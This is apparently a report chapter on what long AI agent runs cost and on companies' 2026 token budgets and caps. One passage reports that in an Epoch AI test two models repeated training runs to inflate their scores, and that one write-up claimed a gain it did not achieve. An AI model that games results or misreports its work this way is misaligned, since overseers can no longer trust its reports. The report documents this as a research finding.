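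Proving the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture took a longer run. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2008. It rules out an exponential quantum advantage over ordinary computers when the data are random and lack the hidden patterns that quantum computers exploit. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in November 2026. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company ran several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model on its own infrastructure and had a complete proof during the third day. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies the model as an early version of Fable 5.2.

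Physical Superintelligence published the paper, the code and the Lean files under an open license, but didn't disclose the number of instances, the tokens they used or the cost. The duration alone leaves a very wide range of possible token use. In three days, a single instance would use about 37 million tokens at the rate of OpenAI's 25-hour coding run (about half a million an hour), or about 600 million at the average rate of each of the 100 agents on Peter Steinberger's open-source project (about 200 million a day). The total also depends on the unknown number of instances.

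Even the result of a long run can be easy to check. Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, but that is far less work than following the whole argument. According to UA.News, Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct.

Infobae reports that after the proof, the company set the system to work on related problems and improved the result twice. It also describes an unrelated Anthropic project on quantum circuits, in which a single 53-hour run produced one design.

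### Research without a reliable checker

Other research gained much less from large budgets. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that method. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments, worth thousands of dollars, and had no internet access.

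Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training time and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although its write-up reported a gain.

Both models used some of their budget to make their results look better. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the most favorable outcomes, although they noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. A larger budget makes this worse by allowing more repeats.

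The models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had apparently learned about the human method in training. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

Two other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. The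 best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Volunteers had already found the easy improvements, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

The difference from mathematics probably has a lot to do with how results are checked. Lean returns the same result every time it checks a given proof, and a failed attempt uses only tokens, whereas a training experiment uses expensive processors and returns a noisy number. AISI likewise finds that extra compute seems to help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes.

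But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and the company published the successes, whereas Epoch AI chose one research task and reported whatever happened. Success also varies widely within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

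### A narrow result with a large budget

Drexler's definition of a service limits the result, the resources and the time, but a customer who specifies a task precisely learns little about how much computing it will take. The proofs each ended in an exact result, but one cost about $200 in tokens and another kept several copies of a model running into a third day. In the AI research test, experiments cost thousands of dollars and produced almost nothing of value.

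A precise result still has safety benefits, because the owner can reject anything that isn't a valid proof and can check the proof without trusting the system that produced it. Drexler relied on this sort of arrangement too, and a large budget doesn't weaken it. But Lean checks only the proof, not what else the instances did or planned over three days. Epoch AI dealt with part of that risk separately by cutting its agents off from the internet.

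Unsolved problems also make it impossible to set a tight budget, and the safety argument works best when a system has little computing to spare. For a routine software repair, past runs give a rough idea of how much the task needs. Before November 2026, nobody knew how many tokens a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture would take, or whether the conjecture was true. The owner of such a run can only decide how much a chance of success is worth and stop when the money runs out. If a proof turns up early, the run had spare budget from the start that nobody could have known about.

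## What an hour of an AI agent's work costs

Rising costs could hold budgets down even if nobody tries to restrain AI. If an agent costs more than a person doing the same job, a company will usually choose the person, so human wages may limit how much computing anyone buys for a task. In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that some of the best agents were already close to that limit. His calculation starts from time horizons, which METR developed to measure ability rather than cost.

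### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no good timings. An agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. In January, METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228.

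METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon, the curve can take the form

*P(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and *β* = 1, a model succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

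### Ord's hourly cost

Ord calculates the hourly cost of an agent's work by dividing the cost of completing a task exactly as long as the model's time horizon by that horizon. Both lengths are measured by how long the task takes a human, however long the agent takes. If it costs $30 for a model with a two-hour horizon to complete a two-hour task, its work costs $15 an hour.

METR's total bill for testing a model would not give the right cost. METR keeps a model running until its results stop improving, and often well past that point, so the bill includes money that achieved nothing. Ord used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at each level of spending per task. Suppose a model has these results, which are invented for illustration:

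| Spending limit per task | Time horizon | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 12 minutes | $1.00 |
| $0.40 | 40 minutes | $0.60 |
| $0.80 | 60 minutes | $0.80 |
| $1.60 | 75 minutes | $1.28 |
| $3.20 | 84 minutes | $2.29 |
| $6.40 | 88 minutes | $4.36 |

The first doubling of the limit more than triples the horizon, so the hourly cost falls. It is lowest at 40 cents, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond that point, doubling the limit less than doubles the horizon, so the hourly cost rises.

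Ord's saturation point is where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. At that rate, doubling spending lengthens the horizon by about 7%. In the table, the step from $1.60 to $3.20 adds 12% and the next step adds 5%, so the saturation point is at roughly $3.20. Going from the sweet spot to the saturation point multiplies spending per task by eight, doubles the horizon and nearly quadruples the cost per hour.

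Reading the real chart this way, Ord put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour. The lowest rates for the AI agents on the chart ranged from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Near their limits, Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, or $525 an attempt. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt at the longer tasks therefore cost about $240, roughly 25 times the $10 for the shorter ones, though the tasks were less than three times as long.

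Suppose a company tries an agent first, can check the result for free, and gives any failures to the engineer. If the agent fails half the time, this saves money only if the agent costs less than half as much as the engineer, or less than $60 an hour. On a 45-minute task, using GPT-5 and having the engineer redo its occasional failures costs about $55 on average, compared with $90 for the engineer alone. On a two-hour task, it costs $360, compared with $240. Retrying doesn't solve the problem, because many failures are on tasks that the model always fails. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results are mixed, a second attempt after a failure has only a one-in-six chance of succeeding.

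Among the models on the chart, those with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord regards this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend partly reflects growing spending, and practical use of agents will fall further behind what they can do in tests. He compares the best results to Formula 1 racing because they show what is possible rather than what is practical.

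### How far to trust the figures

Ord lists several weaknesses himself. The chart covers few models. METR had estimated its prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of the older o1, and Ord would not be surprised if the true costs were several times lower. If o3 was five times cheaper, its $350 figure would fall to $70. Some curves also jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit trend lines, which are needed to support a claim about exponential growth over time.

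Dividing a spending limit by a horizon also tends to overstate the cost of a typical task. Suppose a model usually completes one-hour tasks for $1, but needs $10 for the few four-hour tasks it can do. With a $1 limit, it would fail those four-hour tasks, which would lower METR's fitted curve and shorten the horizon. If the model needs the $10 limit to reach a horizon of 1.5 hours, Ord's method gives $6.67 an hour, although most of the one-hour tasks cost $1.

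The horizons are uncertain too. The people METR timed were new to the projects, so METR thinks an experienced employee would probably be faster, which would make the agent's work cost more per hour of that employee's time. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so GPT-5's cost of $120 an hour could be anywhere from $52 to $276.

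Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rise in Ord's hourly costs may come from models moving past the easier 2-to-30-minute range.

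### Larger tasks or more computing per hour

In February 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord in a forum post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which separates paying for more computing on the same task from giving an agent a larger task. He proposes measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a human would charge. If agents take on larger tasks at the same share, the bills grow but the agents remain as good a bargain as before. They get closer to costing more than people only if the share rises.

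The difference is large after the task length has doubled a few times. The table starts with a one-hour task that costs an agent $6 and an engineer $120. In the first case, doubling the task's length doubles the agent's cost. In the second, it multiplies the agent's cost by eight, a rate that Greenblatt gives as an example of poor but still useful returns in some fields where answers are easy to check.

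| Human time | Engineer | Agent, constant share | Agent, eightfold per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $6 (5%) | $6 (5%) |
| 2 hours | $240 | $12 (5%) | $48 (20%) |
| 4 hours | $480 | $24 (5%) | $384 (80%) |
| 8 hours | $960 | $48 (5%) | $3,072 (320%) |

If the share is constant, the company has no economic reason to avoid moving on to a task that takes a month. But with an eightfold increase per doubling, an agent that succeeds half the time is already not worth its price on a four-hour task.

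Greenblatt's graphs use invented data, as he says, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of growth has occurred. He suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best measurements supporting his view come from AISI, whose power law implies that an eight-hour task needs between four and eight times the tokens of a one-hour task, so the share stays steady or falls as tasks get longer. But the law is based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and most runs use more.

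Ord's figures instead show how costs rise when one model is given longer tasks, up to the limit of what it can do. GPT-5 cost 11% of the engineer's rate on 45-minute tasks and 100% on two-hour tasks. A later model that handles two-hour tasks comfortably might do them at 11%. On this reading both are right, and costs climb steeply for anyone who wants the longest tasks that today's models can manage, but much less for anyone willing to wait for later models.

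Their exchange below the post narrowed the disagreement but didn't end it. Ord pointed out that in the early part of some curves, the horizon grows as roughly the fifth power of spending, which is better than the proportional growth Greenblatt had assumed. But newer models weren't always better value, since o1 outperformed o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets in another METR chart. Ord added that even a newer model that does better at every price can have a more expensive saturation point. Its best hourly rate cannot be worse, however, because the newer model gets at least as much done for the same money at the old model's sweet spot.

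Greenblatt's strongest objection was that the chart's curves came from agents METR had not asked to work cheaply. The curves show what those agents would have achieved if someone had stopped them early, and an agent that knows it has only a dollar to spend might work quite differently. Ord agreed that the curves do not show the best possible result at each price.

### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

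Ord compared models that were all among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI objects that this leaves out how fast the price of an existing ability falls. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

Its example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy at high reasoning effort. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell threefold. If costs kept falling at that pace, they would drop about fivefold in a year, which is the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

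Costs are falling for several reasons. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and train models to reason more concisely. Better software and newer processors make each token cheaper to produce. Epoch AI imagines that when an AI can first rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, the job costs $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, it still costs $2,000 after two years.

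At these rates, o3's $350 an hour, Ord's highest figure, would fall below the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. A cost ceiling like this delays the use of an ability rather than preventing it. But the decline in prices may slow. Epoch AI thinks very small models probably cannot become strong general agents, however well developers train them, and that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. Such models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of real work may have fallen less than the price of benchmark performance.

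Gundlach and colleagues, cited in METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' ability, found that a fixed level of ability becomes dramatically cheaper while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. A company that always wants the leading model's best work may therefore see its bills rise every year, even as work of last year's quality becomes almost free.

### What agents cost in 2026

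Nobody can simply repeat Ord's calculation for the newest models, because their time horizons are too long for the test. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

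In July, METR (2026) introduced a measure that includes cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model quickly in which the best agents gained only about 1%. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, costing very roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

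Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $1,000 and another 0.2% for the next $2,000. If a human would also gain 1.2% for $3,000, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. A sensible owner would stop the agent at $1,000, because a human would gain 0.8% for the remaining $2,000, four times as much as the agent. The owner would then have a 1% improvement that would have cost $2,500 from a human, a saving of $1,500.

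The real expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their final programs again. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought the contest's organizer would accept only about 70% of their changes. On this task, then, the cost of human labor does limit what an agent is worth. METR cautions that the estimate of human cost is rough and that a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

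The agents had constant access to powerful processors, and experiments took about 70% to 90% of the money in most runs. If tokens accounted for the rest, a $10,000 run spent between $1,000 and $3,000 on them. A more economical setup could sharply cut spending on experiments, and a fixed dollar budget could then buy several times as many tokens.

Prices for similar work differ widely between models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of long AI research and development tasks, gave each model three attempts and recorded its best score. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 per task, more than five times the $16.50 for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.772. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored somewhat lower at $4.30.

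The gap is wider still on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long tasks at the command line. Models averaged 262 calls, 94 minutes and $48 per task. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, but each one it solved cost $838, compared with $19 for the Chinese model Hunyuan hy4. Judging by its costs, hy4 solved only about a fifth of the tasks, probably the easier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second, cost roughly a sixth as much as Astra in total. At Ord's rate, $838 pays for seven hours of an engineer's time, so Astra saves money only on tasks that would take an engineer longer than that.

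### Limits in tokens, dollars and human wages

A budget fixed in tokens restricts long tasks first. If AISI's rough figures are right, a limit of 10 million tokens would allow many tasks that take a person an hour and rule out nearly all that take a week. This follows from Greenblatt's view that larger tasks need more tokens, and even more strongly from Ord's view that the best models need more tokens for each hour of work. But each year models can do more with the same number of tokens. The 10 million limit would have kept o4-mini well below the FrontierMath score it achieved, while GPT-5.2 could match that score using half the limit. A model that needs fewer tokens to solve a mathematics problem may also need fewer to work out a plan its owner didn't ask for.

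A budget fixed in dollars buys more AI work as costs fall. If costs fall tenfold a year, $50 will pay in three years for work that costs $50,000 now. If they fall fivefold a year, it will take a little over four years. If Ord is right, a dollar limit does keep a company away from the most advanced work at any given time, but only until the price of that work falls. Anyone who wants the restriction to last would have to keep lowering the limit.

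A budget set as a share of human cost grows with the task. At 10% of an engineer's rate, an agent gets $12 for an hour's work and $480 for a forty-hour week. On Ord's figures, this would have limited GPT-5 to tasks of about 45 minutes and excluded o3 entirely, because o3's lowest rate was a third of the engineer's. On Greenblatt's view, it hardly restricts anything, because the share can stay constant as tasks grow. It comes closest to Drexler's idea of giving a system about as much as its task needs, but the amount left over still grows with the budget. At $40 per million tokens, 1% of the hourly budget buys 3,000 tokens, and 1% of the weekly budget buys 120,000.

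The share also has to refer to a person who could do the work. METR expects that agents will eventually outperform people at every budget on some tasks, and the expenditure horizon will then have no finite value. Some buyers already pay more for agents than a person's wage. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, compared with $960 for eight hours of Ord's engineer. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open for 18 years, so the owner could not have used an hourly rate to judge when the computing had become too expensive.

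## How companies spent on AI and then capped it in 2026

A company that pays a flat subscription has little reason to work out what an agent costs per hour, because its bill doesn't depend on how many tokens its staff use. Agents strained this arrangement because they can run all night. *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* (Tom's Guide, 2025) describes programmers who ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, around the clock. One of them used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan, and Anthropic announced weekly limits.

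In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved some business services to billing by token, according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*, published in June. The software company Workato, whose 1,300 employees had started using agents the previous summer, switched in May, and its spending rose sevenfold on the first day. Most of the rise was presumably a cost that the flat price had hidden, since staff were unlikely to have done seven times as much work that day. GitHub made a similar change to its coding assistant, Copilot. Metered use brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to share-prospectus figures in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

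### Rankings that rewarded heavy use

Many employers were pushing staff to use more AI just as AI use began to be billed by the token. Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* reports that Accenture and Coinbase told employees they could hurt their careers or lose their jobs if they failed to embrace AI. At Starbucks, a quarter of technology employees' bonuses depended on department goals that included AI adoption. Some companies counted the tokens employees used, and workers called the resulting contest "tokenmaxxing".

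The best-known ranking of employees by token use was Claudeonomics, a dashboard built by a Meta employee. The Information reported on it in April, and The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* repeats the figures. The dashboard covered more than 85,000 employees, who used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, about as many as 47 agents on Peter Steinberger's open-source project used in a month. Some employees left agents running for hours just to climb the ranking. The dashboard went offline two days after the report, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had not asked the employee to remove it.

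Nobody outside Meta knows what those tokens cost, and the published estimates differ by a factor of 40:

- IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) gives its figure in the headline and shows no working. It implies an average price of about $3.70 per million tokens.
- Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* (2026) estimates $900 million from public prices, or $15 per million.
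- Mensah (2026), in *Meta's 'Claudeonomics'*, puts the cost at $9 billion, or $150 per million.

The last figure is almost certainly wrong, since it would equal more than half of what all of Anthropic's customers paid in six months. The $900 million figure also looks high, because most of an agent's tokens are cheap cached input. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) estimates that Meta was spending at least about $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, or roughly $350 million a month for 85,000 employees. Meta told staff in June that it was on track to spend billions on AI use in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Tech workers maxed out their AI use*. A few hundred million dollars for the month is therefore plausible, before any discount.

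Amazon closed its own leaderboard in May. Employees had been giving agents throwaway tasks to raise their scores, and a senior vice president asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". For a few months, these companies rewarded the kind of waste Drexler had expected them to remove.

### The limits that followed

Uber had also ranked its engineers by AI use. Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Accounts differ on what the budget covered. The IET (2026) describes it as the entire AI budget, Bloomberg as the annual budget for Claude Code, and Huang and colleagues as the budget for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None gives the amount. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become,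 which would make the overrun partly a forecasting error.

An Uber spokesperson then confirmed a cap to Bloomberg, whose article *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) says each employee could spend $1,500 a month on each coding tool. An employee who used two tools could therefore spend $3,000, although some later reports give $1,500 as the limit for all tools together. Willison calculates that two full allowances would equal about 11% of a median Uber engineer's pay.

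Other companies followed during the summer. Walmart limited employees' token use on its in-house agent, and Meta announced that limits were coming after an "exponential increase" in costs. AT&T restricted some employees' access to Copilot, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Reports on Microsoft conflict. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* describes new limits on engineers' spending, whereas ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* reports that Microsoft has no formal cap. Both could be true if Microsoft set budgets for departments instead of individuals, as TechCentral.ie's *Apple cuts AI budgets for engineers to rein in rising costs* suggests.

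Apple's limits became public in November, when Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that the company had cut the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October. He also reported that Apple was considering a limit of $100 for some engineering teams and a cut from $100 to $25 for some other staff. Gurman's sources were unnamed, and Apple declined to comment. The $200 limit comes to $4,200 over 21 working days, which is still generous compared with Uber's limit.

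### What the caps limit

Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue, spoke to more than 50 companies in June. They found that most had a cap, but at very different levels. The table combines some of their cases with the limits at Uber, Apple, the advertising agency PMG and the corporate card company Ramp. The last two come from trade publications. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* covers PMG, and Ramp described its own rule in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*.

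| Company | Limit | What it covers | How to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, June | $1,500 a month | One employee's use of one coding tool | Case-by-case approval |
| Apple, October | $200 a day | Each of some engineers | Exemption from senior leaders |
| Aerospace manufacturer | $250 a month | Each employee | Request a higher budget |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 to $4,000 a month | Each developer or data scientist, by seniority | Talk to a manager |
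| PMG | $50 a day | Each employee | Reach the limit more than once |
| US airline | A share of expected revenue | Each project | Not reported |
| Ramp | No frontier models | Some tasks that repeat overnight | Not reported |

Most of these limits apply to a person over a day or a month, so they put little restriction on a single task. An Apple engineer could spend the whole $200 on one problem, the same amount OpenAI's model used on average for each of its ten solutions in mathematics and computer science. An Uber engineer with $1,500 could pay for five runs like the 14-hour MirrorCode project and have money left over. The limits do restrict the company's total spending. If all 5,000 of Uber's engineers used their full allowance on one tool, they would spend $7.5 million a month.

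Many of the limits can also be raised. At the aerospace company, some heavy users spent their monthly $250 in four days, and the company later let employees ask for more. The advertising agency Brainlabs sets "checkpoints" where a department head reviews the employee's output and moves good work up to a higher spending tier. The airline ties spending to what a project should earn, much as the best budget in the earlier toy model rises with the value of the task. In each case a person can stop the increase, but they are judging whether the work is worth the money, so a manager who approves another $500 has no particular reason to look at what else the agent was planning.

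A cap also does little to reduce waste below it. The company pays for all use up to the limit, so an employee who wants the best result can choose the highest effort setting every time. A training penalty that starts only above a threshold has the same weakness. Some employees also get around the limit. Huang and colleagues describe people who draft their ideas in Microsoft's unmetered Copilot chatbot to save their allowance for Claude or Codex.

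Companies rarely set limits on a single task. Ramp's rule about overnight loops is one such limit, but it restricts the choice of model rather than the number of tokens. At Uber, the software compacts the record of a session when it reaches 400,000 tokens, and the agent then carries on, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). This makes each call cheaper without ending the task, although Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) describes the rule as a cap of 400,000 tokens per session.

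Per-person limits work best while people start most of the work, and Ramp's data suggest that they still do. Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. If agents were doing more work on their own, the weekend share should have grown. But at Uber, automated agents start a growing share of sessions, including code reviews and responses to alerts. That work doesn't naturally fall under any employee's allowance, and Uber gives those agents separate spending tiers.

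### Why spending slowed while token use grew

Ramp tracks AI spending through payments by more than 70,000 American organizations. Its customers' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). Spending still grew 42% in July 2026, but it grew only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October, even though token use kept rising.

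Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by their average price, and the price was falling quickly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the average at $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 in early September. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that it fell another 21% over a month. If that month was October, token use must have grown by about 29% for spending to rise 1.65% (1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.287).

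Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded from these figures in November that "Jevons paradox broke," in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). He meant that cheaper tokens no longer raised total spending. But the economist William Stanley Jevons was writing about consumption when he argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, and token consumption was still growing. Ramp's figures therefore support the rebound effect that Drexler described in 2023, which also concerns total consumption.

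The rebound was stronger in 2025. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token prices halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%, which implies that spending nearly tripled. By the autumn of 2026, extra use only slightly outweighed the fall in price. The toy model predicts near-constant spending when tokens get cheaper, but the match may be a coincidence, because the model describes one task, whereas Ramp's totals also include new users and new tasks.

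Token counts also overstate the growth in computing. Part of the fall in the average price came from companies switching to smaller models, which use less computing per token. Caching also reduces the computing needed per token, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, found that cached prompts made up more than 85% of its agent traffic.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the slowdown in AI token spending mainly to price competition. OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 Sol in September, and Anthropic greatly reduced the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Kharazian also mentions employee budgets and the use of cheaper models. Nobody has separated the effect of the caps from that of the price cuts.

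The slowdown may already be ending, since token spending in the week to November 15 was 12% higher than a month earlier. The totals depend heavily on the 1% of businesses that account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp revises its figures for this group as late transactions arrive, so one month's rise or fall in the series is weak evidence. Ramp first estimated the group's July spending per employee at about $7,400, then at $7,976. By October, the estimate for July had risen to $9,873, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

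### What sellers gain from longer answers

Under a flat subscription, every additional token costs the seller money and the buyer nothing. In November, Elon Musk told subscribers who had used up their weekly allowance days early that the cost of serving SpaceX's Grok Bot was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Billing by token reverses the incentive, because the buyer pays for each token and the seller earns a margin on it.

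*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which providers choose how much computing to use and customers choose a provider. In one example, a provider can answer questions with little reasoning or a lot, and charges 25% more than its costs either way. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth two cents to the customer.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Provider's profit | Customer's gain |
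|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.06 | $1.09 |
| A lot | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 |

With longer reasoning, the provider makes four times the profit, but the customer's gain falls by half, and together they are 35 cents worse off. The customer stays because the only rival in the example offers a gain of at most 38 cents. If a rival offered 60 cents, the provider would have to return to short reasoning or lose the sale. In experiments with open models, such markets lost up to 19% of their possible value.

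Real customers have more control than this, because they can choose an effort level, but they often can't see the reasoning they pay for. A dishonest provider could also overstate the number of tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a short text that a model produced as four tokens. The provider could report seven, because the same letters can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character, which would remove the reason to do this. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes attaching signed receipts to model calls so that an auditor could match them to the bill.

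Neither remedy would stop a provider from making the model write more than necessary. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed on four open models that hidden changes, such as an instruction the user never sees, could make answers more than ten times longer. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. They also developed a test in which an auditor sends a question twice, the second time asking for more detail. If the provider is already lengthening its answers, the request adds relatively little length.

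Seven of the 15 commercial services that Chen and colleagues tested behaved as if the provider were lengthening answers. The researchers count any undisclosed change that adds billable tokens, even one meant to improve the answer, so the result does not prove fraud. It also isn't evidence about any particular leading lab. Some developers have clearly tried to reduce token use, including those of Kimi K3 and Inkling, who penalized it in training. A provider with more demand than its processors can serve also gains little from padding answers, since it could sell the same processor time to another customer.

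Competition gives sellers another reason for restraint. According to Ramp's data, more businesses regularly switch between providers than ever before, and many use a router, a program that sends each task to the cheapest model likely to handle it. However, competition on the price per token works only if buyers also track how many tokens each job takes. A model with half the price per token that uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more per job. Uber therefore measures what its automated agents cost per finished code change or review.

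Nick Elprin, a co-founder of the software company Domino Data Lab, expects pricing to move toward payment by result. That would shift the cost of extra tokens back to the seller and give it the incentive to economize that Drexler assumed. The seller would still pay for long reasoning that earned back its cost.

### Waste and the fear of falling behind

Companies worried that their AI spending was not worthwhile, but they also feared missing out on something their competitors had. Uber's operating chief, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he could not connect rising token use to more useful features for customers. He expected Uber's engineering organization to start weighing token costs against headcount, a practical case of Ord's comparison between an agent and an engineer. Cisco's product chief, Jeetu Patel, however, told the Financial Times that his engineers wanted more tokens and that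 "we have to figure out a way to fund it".
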